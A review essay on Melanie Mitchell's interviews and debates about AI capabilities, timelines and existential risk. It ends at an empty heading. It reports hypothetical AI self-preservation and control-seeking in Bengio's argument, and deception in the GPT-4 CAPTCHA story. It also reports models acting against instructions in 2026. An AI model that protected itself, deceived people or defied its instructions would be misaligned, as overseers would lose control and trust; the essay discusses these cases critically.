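# Melanie Mitchell's podcast appearances and interviews on AI capabilities and risk

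## Background and the Mindscape interview of 2019

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems. She works on abstraction and analogy in people and machines. Since 2019 she has also been a prominent sceptic about how close artificial intelligence (AI) has come to human intelligence. In interviews she usually argues that human-level AI is harder to build than its developers think, and that superintelligence is poorly defined.

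According to Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, Mitchell was teaching high school mathematics in New York when she read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the 1979 book by the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter. She tracked Hofstadter down, talked him into giving her an internship, and then joined his new lab at the University of Michigan as a doctoral student. The two spent six years on a program called Copycat. She graduated in 1990, during one of the field's slumps, known as AI winters, and told Lex Fridman in *Melanie Mitchell* that she was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her CV. Her long interviews began when her book for general readers, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, came out in 2019.

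Some terms recur throughout the interviews. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a signal on. Training means showing the network examples and changing the weights to reduce its errors. Deep learning means training many-layered networks on large amounts of data. A large language model, the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Scaling means improving a model by giving it more data, computing power and weights. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items used to score and compare systems.

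Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, though Mitchell thinks the term has no agreed definition. A superintelligence would far exceed humans at nearly every mental task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin on that scale. Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, causes and people that humans use without noticing. Embodiment is the view, which Mitchell leans towards, that human-like intelligence depends on having a body and acting in the world.

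Her main public conversations on these subjects run from 2019 to 2026:

- 14 October 2019: episode 68 of Mindscape, the podcast of the physicist Sean Carroll
- late 2019: episode 61 of the podcast of Lex Fridman, an AI researcher who was then working on self-driving cars
- 2021: the Quanta interview on analogy, among others
- June 2023: the Munk Debate in Toronto, on whether AI poses an existential threat
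- 2023: Machine Learning Street Talk, a podcast on AI research
- up to 2026: further interviews on what AI can do and on the hype around it

### The Google meeting

In *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense*, Carroll had Mitchell start with a story from the book. About five years earlier, Google's AI group had invited Hofstadter to its offices in Mountain View, and Mitchell went along. The engineers expected a talk about how to advance AI, but Hofstadter told them how much AI terrified him.

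Hofstadter had spent decades thinking about what is deepest in human minds, and he feared learning that it was easy to copy. This fear was unusual and had little to do with machines taking over. The composer David Cope had written a program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence, that used fairly simple statistical pattern matching to compose in the style of others. Hofstadter played one of its Chopin imitations to music theorists and composers at the Eastman School of Music, and they could not tell it from real Chopin. If "cheap tricks" could do that, he thought, then something he revered was less profound than he had believed. The engineers were confident that deep learning was bringing human-level AI much closer.

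Mitchell came away confused by both sides. She told Carroll that she felt neither the terror nor the optimism ("I don't share either"), and she wrote the book to find out the actual state of the field. Carroll was not ready to side with working researchers against outsiders such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who had warned about AI. He said that people immersed in daily difficulties can miss the possibility of something big. Mitchell agreed that this was the question she had wanted to step back and ask.

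### What the machines were missing

She did not deny the successes. Deep learning had made speech recognition work, and face recognition, and machines had passed the best human players at chess and Go. Her doubt was about what the networks had learned. In one experiment she described, researchers trained a network to recognise fire trucks and then used photo editing to paste the trucks into pictures at odd angles: upside down, sideways, up in the sky. A person would still see a fire truck. The network misclassified them. During training, it could have picked up on anything in the photographs that happened to go along with fire trucks, and nobody can read off from millions of weights which features it used. (She made a similar point with the video game Breakout.)

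Mitchell said the network lacked common sense. People know that a dropped ball falls and that the world is made up of objects that persist and act on one another. Some of this knowledge may be innate, and babies learn the rest early. Her example for driving was a snowman beside the road. Any driver knows that it will not step into traffic, but she said a computer has no way of knowing that, or of telling whether a dog is on a leash.

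Such knowledge is easy to overlook because using it takes no effort. Mitchell quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, as saying that "easy things are hard". Recognising your mother and describing the view from a window both proved very difficult for computers, while Go, which people train at for years, proved achievable. She thought this explained much of the field's over-optimism, because researchers judge a task's difficulty by how hard it feels to them and are unaware of most of the mental work involved.

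Mitchell doubted that writing down common-sense knowledge by hand would work. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had spent some thirty years on Cyc, a huge list of statements in a logical language, such as that every human has a mother, nobody can be in two places at once, and coffee left in a cold room cools down. Carroll mentioned an estimate that Cyc was 5% of the way there. Mitchell did not know how anyone could arrive at that figure, since nobody can list everything a person knows. She thought it more likely that machines would need a few basic concepts built in, such as object and cause, and would learn the rest. Many deep learning researchers regarded building in concepts as cheating, because they had watched hand-built systems prove brittle for decades and wanted everything to come from data.

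The fire truck example shows that one network's category differed from ours, but more varied pictures might fix that, so the example does not settle the dispute. Fridman raised roughly this objection a little later, saying that such failures are often due to flaws in the data. Mitchell agreed that this was the key question and said she did not know the answer. She bet that a machine given only raw data, with nothing innate, would not learn to divide a complicated world into the right concepts.

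### Copycat and the case for analogy

Her own research approached the problem through puzzles with letters. Suppose that ABC changes to ABD. What should PQRS change to? Most people say PQRT. But the single example fits several rules, and Mitchell went through the rivals with Carroll:

| Rule that turns ABC into ABD | Result for PQRS |
|---|---|
| Replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet | PQRT |
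| Replace the last letter with D | PQRD |
| Replace every C with D | PQRS (it has no C) |
| Replace any string with ABD | ABD |

There is no logical reason to prefer any one rule over another. Carroll compared the puzzle to a familiar point in the philosophy of science, that infinitely many theories fit any set of data. People still settle on the first rule, and Copycat was an attempt to model how they do it.

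Copycat started with fixed knowledge of the order of the alphabet and the concepts of successor and sameness. Many small pieces of code, which Mitchell calls agents, then examined the strings. One might find that A, B and C follow each other in the alphabet and mark them as a group in a shared workspace. Others built links between the marked items. The contents of the workspace influenced where agents looked next, so early guesses guided later perception. Mitchell contrasted this with the image networks of 2019, which applied the same filters to every part of a picture. Copycat could not form new concepts, and Mitchell admitted to Quanta Magazine that she and Hofstadter never found out how to extend it from letter strings to domains that people care about.

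Mitchell, following Hofstadter, defines analogy broadly, as seeing that two different situations are essentially the same. Americans who called the Iran-Contra affair "Irangate" were likening it to Watergate, although the countries and the crimes differed. A friend who hears your story and replies "the same thing happened to me" is also making an analogy, as is anyone who sees a cyclist holding a leash, with a dog trotting alongside, and immediately recognizes this as walking the dog. On this view, every use of a concept in a new situation is a small analogy, and common sense depends on analogy because people handle the unfamiliar by mapping it onto something they know.

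In 2021 Mitchell told Quanta that a network trained on millions of pictures of bridges could never get from there to "bridging the gender gap", but language models now explain that phrase with ease. Her letter puzzles test whether a machine thinks like a person, since, as she told Carroll, the "right" answer is the one people give. A machine that answers PQRD fails that test but might still do a useful job. The test suited her purposes because she described her research as an attempt to understand intelligence, not to build smarter machines. The difference between thinking like a person and doing a useful job matters more when the argument turns to cars.

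### Her worries, and the next fifty years

Carroll asked Mitchell whether she worried about superintelligent AI taking over the world. "That's the least of my worries right now," she said. She thought it was very far away and was not sure the idea made sense. She was a lot more worried about deepfakes and other fake media. She said she worried most about surveillance and privacy, and she was also concerned about companies deploying AI systems before they are ready.

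By 2019, banks were already using algorithms to decide on loans, and Mitchell mentioned that algorithms were also used to decide who qualifies for food stamps. Systems that learn from skewed data reproduce the skew. Commercial face recognition, for example, made more errors on African Americans because the training pictures were mainly of white men. She wanted tests for such bias, modelled on the ones psychologists give to people, and more care over how representative the data are. Attempts to remove bias from finished systems had limited success, and pushing them too far made the systems less accurate.

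Mitchell could imagine that the world in fifty years would have much better chatbots, "incredibly good" deepfakes, and AI laws, perhaps including one requiring robots to identify themselves. She feared a complete surveillance state and expected an arms race between the technology and people who did not want it to control them. Carroll suggested that chatbots might be good company for lonely people, which she found a little scary because nobody knew what the effects would be. She gave no dates within the fifty years, so her predictions are hard to judge, though much better chatbots arrived in about three years.

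### Driving as a test

Self-driving cars were her main practical example of the common-sense problem. She told Carroll that people always think the job is 90% done, and then "the real world bites back". Most driving is uneventful, but unlikely events cause trouble, such as a fire engine turning on its siren or a tumbleweed in the road. She described this to Fridman as a long tail. There are so many rare situations that no training set contains them all, and a car without common sense will get some of them wrong. Coping with anything that might come up would take something like full human intelligence.

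Mitchell thought it fair to expect autonomous cars to end up safer than human drivers, who set a low bar because they get drunk and look at their phones. She predicted that the meaning of "self-driving" would narrow. Certain areas would get the needed mapping and sensors, and cars would do fine there without full common sense. She thought a car that could take a sleeping passenger anywhere was a very long way off.

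Most of that has held up. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). It works in mapped areas, as she expected. Waymo (2020) described how staff first drive sensor-equipped cars by hand down each street of a new location to build a three-dimensional map with lane lines and traffic signals. The company planned to begin the same way in Munich, as The Next Web's *Waymo is coming to Munich, with commercial service targeted for late 2027* (2026) reported. Her idea of areas fitted out with sensors has less support, since the sensors Waymo describes are on the cars.

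Waymo's safety record is strong. Over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, the company counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the rate of 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. These are Waymo's own figures, but an outside study also found that its cars crash less often. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit, took 736 crash reports from several driverless-car companies and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, about 22% of them. Its study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The gap varied by city, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did slightly worse than people.

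Mitchell told Fridman she had read that driverless cars brake for obstacles that are not there, and that their most common accident was a human driver rear-ending them. That detail needs correcting. Front-to-rear collisions are still the largest group among Waymo's injury crashes, but Waymo had 88 of them, while human drivers would have had about 169 over the same distance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in the IIHS study, other drivers rear-ended driverless cars 40% less often than human-driven ones.

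On city streets, the lack of human-like common sense has done much less harm than Mitchell's snowman example would suggest. Fridman had told her that he was becoming less sceptical because good engineering and carefully chosen training data kept reducing the long tail of rare situations that cars couldn't handle. The crash figures support him on that point, but her larger claim still stands because nobody has built a car that can drive itself under all conditions.

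Waymo's freeway incidents in 2026 were examples of the long tail, the many rare situations that driverless cars can handle badly. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On 11 November the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, having offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

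Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. The pause bears on Mitchell's argument because it was the second of the year. Similar incidents in May had led to corrective measures, but the cars kept entering construction zones. A human driver who has understood one closed lane rarely needs correcting at the next. Sataua notes that remote staff can also step in when a car meets a problem, so people still supply some of the judgement. The 82% figure doesn't show how safe the cars are on freeways, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes them.

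## Timelines and superintelligence in the interviews of 2019 and 2021

Mitchell told Carroll that superintelligent AI was very far away but gave no date. In the episode he released on 28 December 2019, Fridman asked her how many years it would take to create something she would accept as having human-level or superhuman intelligence, and admitted that the question was unfair. She answered "more than a hundred years". When he returned to the figure over an hour later, she raised it to "maybe even more than 500 years" and added that she didn't know.

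Mitchell preferred to measure the distance to human-level intelligence in discoveries, and she liked an estimate quoted in her book that it is a hundred Nobel prizes away. She thought the methods of 2019 would keep improving at narrow tasks but had fundamental limits. Her main complaint was about supervised learning, in which people label every training example with the right answer. If she had to bet, she would bet that nobody could build human-level intelligence without first understanding a good deal about the human mind. She said she might be wrong, since huge networks and big data had already gone further than she expected despite having nothing to do with how minds work.

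A hundred years was a long forecast even then. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) cites surveys from 2016 and 2018 in which the median AI researcher gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2060. It also quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who predicted in 2008 that human-level AI would arrive in the mid-2020s.

Laboratory leaders now give timelines of a few years. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years. In November, according to Digg, Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%. An outside panel gave later dates. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.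 The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

None of these forecasts answers quite the same question that Fridman asked. The panel's dates assume that the milestone comes this century, which rules out Mitchell's answer, and laboratory leaders have an interest in sounding confident. Still, her estimate looks much less plausible now. She based it largely on the limits of supervised learning, but later language models learn mostly from unlabelled text. She had told Fridman that learning without labels was probably the key, as the deep learning researcher Yann LeCun argued, but she expected it to be harder than people thought.

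### Four fallacies

In her 2021 paper, Mitchell tries to explain why forecasts of human-level AI keep failing, and she blames four mistaken assumptions. In 1960 Herbert Simon declared that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Claude Shannon expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Such promises attracted funding, which dried up when the results disappointed. At the field's fiftieth anniversary John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", admitted that AI had been harder than he and his colleagues thought. Mitchell discussed the four assumptions on Machine Learning Street Talk (episode 57), in the Jim Rutt Show's *Melanie Mitchell on Why AI is Hard*, and in Increments' *Four Central Fallacies of AI Research* (2022).

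One mistaken belief Mitchell identifies is that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. When a machine performs impressively at one task, people assume that the field has moved closer to general AI. IBM called its Watson system a first step into a new era of computing, and others described the language model GPT-3 as a step toward general intelligence. Mitchell borrows a comparison from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The comparison works well for a chess program, which can only play chess, but is harder to apply to a language model, which handles many tasks that nobody trained it for separately.

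Another assumption is that easy things are easy and hard things are hard, the reverse of the Minsky remark she had quoted to Carroll. Her newer example was a rule of thumb from the deep learning researcher Andrew Ng, that AI can probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Mitchell thinks this badly underestimates how much happens in that second. In Catalyzing Computing's *Interview with Melanie Mitchell Part 1*, she pointed to a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that aimed to match the abilities of an 18-month-old baby, years after machines had beaten the world's best at chess and Go. She also used the psychologist Gary Marcus's example of charades, which a six-year-old can play even though it takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. Her list of things that are easy for people and hardest for machines also included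 carrying on a conversation, which is no longer so hard for machines.

The third is the lure of wishful mnemonics, a phrase she took from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976 he complained that researchers would name a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understood something. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still tell that it understood anything. Mitchell finds the same habit in claims that Watson "reads" medical texts or that DeepMind's Go program had a "goal" of winning. The names of benchmarks can mislead in the same way. By 2021 machines had outscored people on a test named General Language Understanding Evaluation, and headlines said that machines understood language better than humans. But a system can often score well on such a test by using statistical shortcuts in the questions, without having the skill the test is named after.

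When Jim Rutt objected that this was not really a fallacy, she agreed that the word might be wrong. (The list was never very fixed. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, has her opening the meeting with five.)

Mitchell received her most hostile mail for questioning the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain. AI researchers have mostly treated a mind as something that takes in data, computes and gives an output. On this view, a computer with the brain's capacity would need only the right software to be intelligent. Mitchell cites work in psychology and neuroscience suggesting that people build even abstract concepts out of bodily experience, and that emotions are part of how they think. Critics replied that Stephen Hawking did brilliant physics while almost completely paralysed, and that a person who loses an arm stays intelligent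 while one who loses a head does not. She told Rutt she found these arguments specious. Hawking's case, at least, is weak evidence about whether a mind could develop without a body, because he grew up able-bodied.

Rutt then raised a better objection, asking why a machine's intelligence should resemble ours even if human intelligence requires emotion. Mitchell said this was a good debate to have. A machine that works among people must understand their motives and feelings, and she doubted that it could do so without something like emotion of its own, though she did not claim to know. I think this question underlies most of her dispute with Russell and Bostrom.

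### The case against superintelligence

Mitchell had already used the idea in the autumn of 2019, in the New York Times article *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (Mitchell, 2019). It answered an article in the same newspaper by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Russell imagined a superintelligent climate-control system that has the job of returning carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to reduce the human population to zero. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had a similar example, a superintelligence that uses up the Earth's resources making paperclips. Both examples depend on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

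Mitchell said these scenarios made no sense to her. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as far smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills.
2. In people, general intelligence comes bound up with emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense. It evolved largely to let us live in groups.
3. Probably nobody can build the intelligence without the rest.
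4. A generally intelligent machine would therefore develop its goals by living in human society, and would pick up values and social judgement along the way.
5. So a machine clever enough to fix the climate would know not to kill people.

Mitchell admitted that she can't prove the third step. To support it, she cited *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which Hofstadter asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast. He answered "perhaps not", because people can't use the complex calculations their neurons constantly do to add up a grocery bill. A thinking machine might be similarly cut off from its own circuits, and so lose the speed and precision that make superintelligence sound so frightening. Carroll saw no practical difficulty in giving such a machine a subroutine for arithmetic. Mitchell agreed, but said the machine would not feel that the calculator was part of itself. Even if she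 is right, the machine could still use the calculator to do arithmetic very fast.

She also told Carroll that intelligence is specific to a niche: animals, including humans, do certain things well because those things helped them survive. She suggested that a machine adapted to a different niche might make sense of quantum mechanics where people can't, but questioned whether anyone would call that superintelligence. This is a fair objection to treating intelligence as a single scale, but it doesn't rule out a machine that outperforms people in a great many niches, which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

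The fifth step is weak because knowing what people want is different from wanting it. A con artist may understand a victim's wishes very well. The orthogonality thesis is about a system's goals, so a superintelligence could understand that people want to live and still pursue something else. Mitchell's argument therefore needs the fourth step, that the machine would come to share human values.

Jeremie Harris, who hosts the Towards Data Science podcast and worries about existential risk himself, pressed her on this in April 2021 (Harris 2021, *Existential risk from AI*). He asked whether sociopaths were a counterexample, and brought up Hitler, who was presumably bright. Mitchell did not think so. She said sociopaths have emotions and social lives and grew up among people like everyone else, but with some kind of deficit. She thought they made a poor analogy for machines, which were nowhere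 near any biological intelligence. But she also said that such people can function well in society and cause great damage, which was close to Harris's concern. When he asked whether caring for others was the critical ingredient of general intelligence, she put more weight on understanding them.

Mitchell's model for giving a machine values was raising children, who are active and autonomous and absorb values from the culture around them. Russell's machine seemed to her superintelligent yet strangely passive, because it depended on someone to supply its objectives. Harris pointed out that Hitler had parents too. Asked whether a badly raised superintelligence could be an existential risk, Mitchell said it was possible but very distant.

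### Side effects, and the debate with Russell

Harris also thought that Mitchell had taken the climate example too literally. He read Russell as saying that the machine's mistake could be less obvious. Most ways of achieving a goal would harm people in some respect, and a creative machine might choose one whose dangers nobody had foreseen. Mitchell called this "a good counter-argument". She considered Bitcoin's inventors brilliant but doubted that they had foreseen the environmental damage from mining it. Stock market flash crashes showed that machines could already cause unforeseen harm. She took this as a reason to worry about unintelligent machines with too much autonomy, but still saw no near-term threat from superintelligent ones.

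She told Harris that she had not seen that kind of subtlety in Russell's arguments. Yet Russell had made much the same case to her in "The Rise of Thinking Machines", an earlier episode of the Munk Debates podcast. According to the Computing Community Consortium, a US computing research body on whose council Mitchell sat, he compared AI developers to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and so lost his food and family. A system built only to maximise clicks on a web page treats the rest of the world as if it didn't matter. Mitchell answered that superintelligence was not a short-term existential risk because the field was so far from it, and that the nearer risks she had listed for Carroll deserved the attention. Her answer is about timing and does not address the Midas problem, which a click-maximiser can have without being superintelligent.

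Fridman read Mitchell a comment on her essay by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Bengio agreed with her impression that human biases are linked to our ability to learn, though he stressed how uncertain this was. He thought, however, that misaligned goals would matter well before any superintelligence, and saw the problem already in powerful companies whose objectives don't match the general good. Mitchell replied that a company's values are those of the people who run it. She agreed that there were problems of value in how people use algorithms, but she understood Russell to mean a machine that makes its own decisions and has what we would call values. She thought such a machine was different in kind from a face-recognition network, though she allowed that the difference might be one of degree. In 2026 AI laboratories reported that capable models had sometimes acted against their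 instructions, which puts today's systems somewhere between her two cases.

Mitchell told Fridman that existential risk from AI was possible and that it was fine for some people to worry about it, but that nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics were more pressing. The newspaper's editors chose the title of her essay. She would not have told readers not to be scared, and her own title would have been something like "superintelligence is not a coherent idea". But if the risk is real and only distant, the case for leaving it until later depends on the hundred-year forecast, which is the part of her position that has held up worst.

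### The test that would change her mind

Mitchell told Harris that most of her colleagues hate the Turing test, but that she is more of a fan. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the judge that it is the human. She had little respect for five-minute versions. ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist with simple templates, had fooled people, and she thought such results mainly showed how gullible we are.

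Mitchell had in mind a much stricter version of the Turing test, from a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who says a machine will pass by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who says it won't. They published the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours apiece, or 24 hours in all. According to the forecasting question *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation will settle the bet. Mitchell told Fridman that she would be willing to call a machine that passed this test intelligent. She told Harris that a pass would surprise her very much and would "move the needle" on whether the system had some general intelligence. She did not say that it would change her view of the risks.

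Machines have since passed shorter tests. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the best-known result, from an experiment that gave judges five minutes to question a person and a model side by side. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reviews that work, including a later 15-minute version, and adds an experiment with no time limit. A Finnish study, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), tested whether a less widely spoken language would reveal the machine.

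| Study | Machine and conditions | How often judges identified it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, online participants | GPT-4.5 with a persona, 5 minutes | 24% of 147 games |
| Jones and Bergen, students | GPT-4.5 with a persona, 5 minutes | 31% of 107 games |
| Jones and Bergen, longer games | GPT-5 with a persona, 15 minutes | 41% |
| Jones and Bergen, longer games | Llama 3.1 with a persona, 15 minutes | 44% |
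| *Cultural Competence in Context* | A language model in Finnish | 47% of 36 games, with 8% undecided |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, no time limit | All but one of 37 games |

In the five-minute games, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the 50% expected from guessing, and so more often than they picked the actual human. Jones and Bergen had told the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without those instructions, it did not pass in both groups.

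Temtsin and colleagues blame the time limit for the earlier positive results, and the narrower margins at 15 minutes fit that explanation. But they tested a model older than GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so their experiment can't separate the effect of more time from the effect of a weaker model. Nobody in these studies spent close to two hours with each candidate. Kurzweil said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* that he did not think 15 minutes was enough. In October 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave an 85% chance that a machine would pass the bet's version of the test before 2030 (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*).

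Mitchell has become less sure that passing the Turing test would prove much. In a 2024 essay for Science, *The Turing Test and our shifting conceptions of intelligence*, she suggested that fluent conversation, like chess, may turn out not to be conclusive evidence of general intelligence. She had described this pattern to Fridman five years earlier, saying that when a machine manages some task, people then decide that the task was not what they meant by intelligence.

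## The Munk debate and Machine Learning Street Talk in 2023

On 22 June 2023, less than seven months after the release of ChatGPT, Mitchell debated existential risk before an audience at a Toronto concert hall. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the motion as "AI research and development poses an existential threat." Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued against it. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead a public call for a pause in AI development, argued for it. The Hub, a Canadian news site, published interviews that the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, recorded with all four before the debate.

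### Mitchell's case against the motion

Mitchell rejected each of the main scenarios in which AI might wipe out humanity. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automatic summary of the recording, she attacked what she called the fallacy of dumb superintelligence. This was her argument against Russell's climate machine, shortened for a six-minute opening statement. She also dismissed the idea that machines might deliberately turn on people, telling The Hub that current systems have no desires or agency of their own.

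Mitchell took misuse more seriously and called it the only plausible scenario. But she said on stage that a terrorist group could carry out a devastating attack with or without AI, since information on making weapons was already online. She also thought society's many institutions and technologies would protect it, because an attacker would have to get through all of them to destroy humanity.

Her last argument was that talk of extinction does harm by drawing attention away from disinformation, bias and job losses, and that it might lead governments to restrict a useful technology, much as unfounded fears about vaccines have led to calls to restrict them. She wanted any assessment of the threat to rest on empirical evidence. She also told Griffiths that a system powerful enough to destroy humanity makes "great marketing".

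One of her examples was a New York Times story that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots) and had lied to the worker. Mitchell looked into it for her newsletter and found that GPT-4 could not hire anyone or use the web. A person had typed everything in and had suggested TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. Her correction was useful, but it only shows how little one model could do by itself in early 2023. Models now browse the web and run programs themselves.

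Her confidence in society's defences is harder to reconcile with what she said two years earlier. When Harris asked her in 2021 whether people would adapt to AI in time, she said no, and that "it's already shown that we can't". She could not imagine laws keeping up with the technology. Harris also asked whether AI might make malicious actors increasingly destructive until something disastrous happened, and she found that "absolutely" plausible. By 2023 she was very optimistic about governments' attempts to regulate AI. A disaster can fall well short of extinction, so the two interviews don't strictly contradict each other. But if institutions couldn't cope with social media, it is unclear why they would protect so well against worse things.

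### The answers from Bengio and Tegmark

Bengio gave his best answer on timing, telling The Hub that he didn't know when superhuman AI would come but would worry even if it were 20 years away, because the world had spent decades doing little about climate change. He had changed his mind because of recent progress, which he said came from more computing power and data, without any scientific advance. He also explained how a machine without human drives could still become dangerous. Surviving helps with almost any goal, so a system that pursues goals has a reason to protect itself, and then to control its surroundings, including people. The machine need not be malevolent or misunderstand anyone for this to happen.

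Tegmark distinguished three dangers: a machine whose goals differ from ours, a person who gives a machine murderous goals, and competition. In the third, nobody attacks anyone, but companies that replace their workers and managers with AI outcompete those that don't, armies and governments follow, and people end up neither needed nor in control. Griffiths put a version of this scenario to Mitchell, who replied that she saw no evidence for it because people are such a big part of AI. Tegmark also argued on stage that developers should have to prove their systems safe before selling them, as drug companies do.

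He was less convincing when he argued from the history of weapons. He said technology's "blast radius" had grown from rocks to nuclear bombs, and superhuman AI would extend it further. Tim Scarfe and David Foster discussed the debate on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) and concluded that he had given no credible mechanism by which this would lead to extinction. Their objection has some force against the analogy, but Bengio had at least sketched a mechanism.

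LeCun's position differed a good deal from Mitchell's. He thought people would build machines smarter than themselves, and compared making them safe to making jet engines safe, a long engineering job that nobody could have done in 1930. He said he had a possible design for safe AI, though nobody had built it. He also bet that the kind of language model behind ChatGPT would disappear within five years. That bet runs until 2028, and so far such models have become more important.

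### The vote

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system later broke down, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, first gave the result as 61% to 39%. A commenter later added the organisers' final count, 64% to 36%. Munk Debates records a three-point swing and a win for Mitchell's side, while Global Nerdy, a technology blog, reported a four-point gain. Rounding may explain the difference.

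So the winning side still had only about a third of the votes. Munk Debates (2023) also announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, which does not follow, because a swing is a net figure. If 13% of the audience moved to Mitchell's side and 10% moved the other way, the swing would also be three points, but 23% would have changed their minds. With these totals, the share who switched could be anything from 3% to 69%, even if the same people voted both times. Nobody knows how many answered the email, and those who did may have differed from the rest of the audience.

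The vote also doesn't show which argument worked. A listener could have opposed the motion because they agreed with Mitchell that superhuman AI is a fantasy, or with LeCun that engineers will make it safe. The result is also poor evidence about the risk itself, because it measures only how persuasive the four debaters were that evening.

A later survey avoided one of these problems by matching each person's answers from before and after an event, which shows who changed their answers and by how much. The Munk figures cannot show this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results, from a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people matched, the median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development was 70% afterwards. But people who go to hear about a book with that title are not a representative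 sample of the public.

### Byrnes's criticism

A few days after the debate, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes published a careful reply to Mitchell and LeCun, *Munk AI debate* (Byrnes, 2023). He supports the motion but also criticises his own side. He thought all four speakers kept drifting from whether the risk exists to when it might arrive and what governments should do. The motion didn't specify a date, he argued, and if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat.

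Byrnes rejected the claim that existential risk is a distraction. By that reasoning, climate change distracts from obesity, and obesity from something else. The claim also depends on the risk being negligible, which Mitchell had to prove. If AI has a better than 10% chance of causing extinction within 50 years, as Byrnes believes, it deserves attention even if other problems get less, and if the chance is negligible, the argument about distraction is unnecessary. Mitchell could fairly answer that attention and money are limited, but deciding how to divide them still requires an estimate of the risk, and she declined to give a number.

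He then listed what he would try to persuade her of:

- Nobody should be 99% sure that AI is more than 30 years from some milestone. Thirty years earlier, deep learning had been an obscure corner of the field.
- Thirty years is part of the foreseeable future. People plan for retirement and for the climate over longer periods than that.
- "Common sense" covers both knowing facts and caring about right and wrong, which brings back the dispute over orthogonality.
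- A threat can be real before anyone has a tested mathematical model of it. If a fleet of alien ships were approaching the Earth, we would take the danger seriously without one.

The alien fleet example is not very persuasive because everyone can see the ships. It supports acting without a model, but only once there is evidence that something is coming. When someone on stage compared AI to a boat heading for a waterfall, Mitchell doubted that the danger existed at all.

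Byrnes's first point weakened Mitchell's case the most. She never said on stage how long the foreseeable future was, but she had told Fridman that human-level AI was more than a hundred years away, so Byrnes read her correctly. His point also did not depend on short timelines. He agreed with her that language models were a dead end, but replied that other researchers were already working on cause and effect, built-in physics and embodiment, the things she thought were missing.

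### Hofstadter changes his mind

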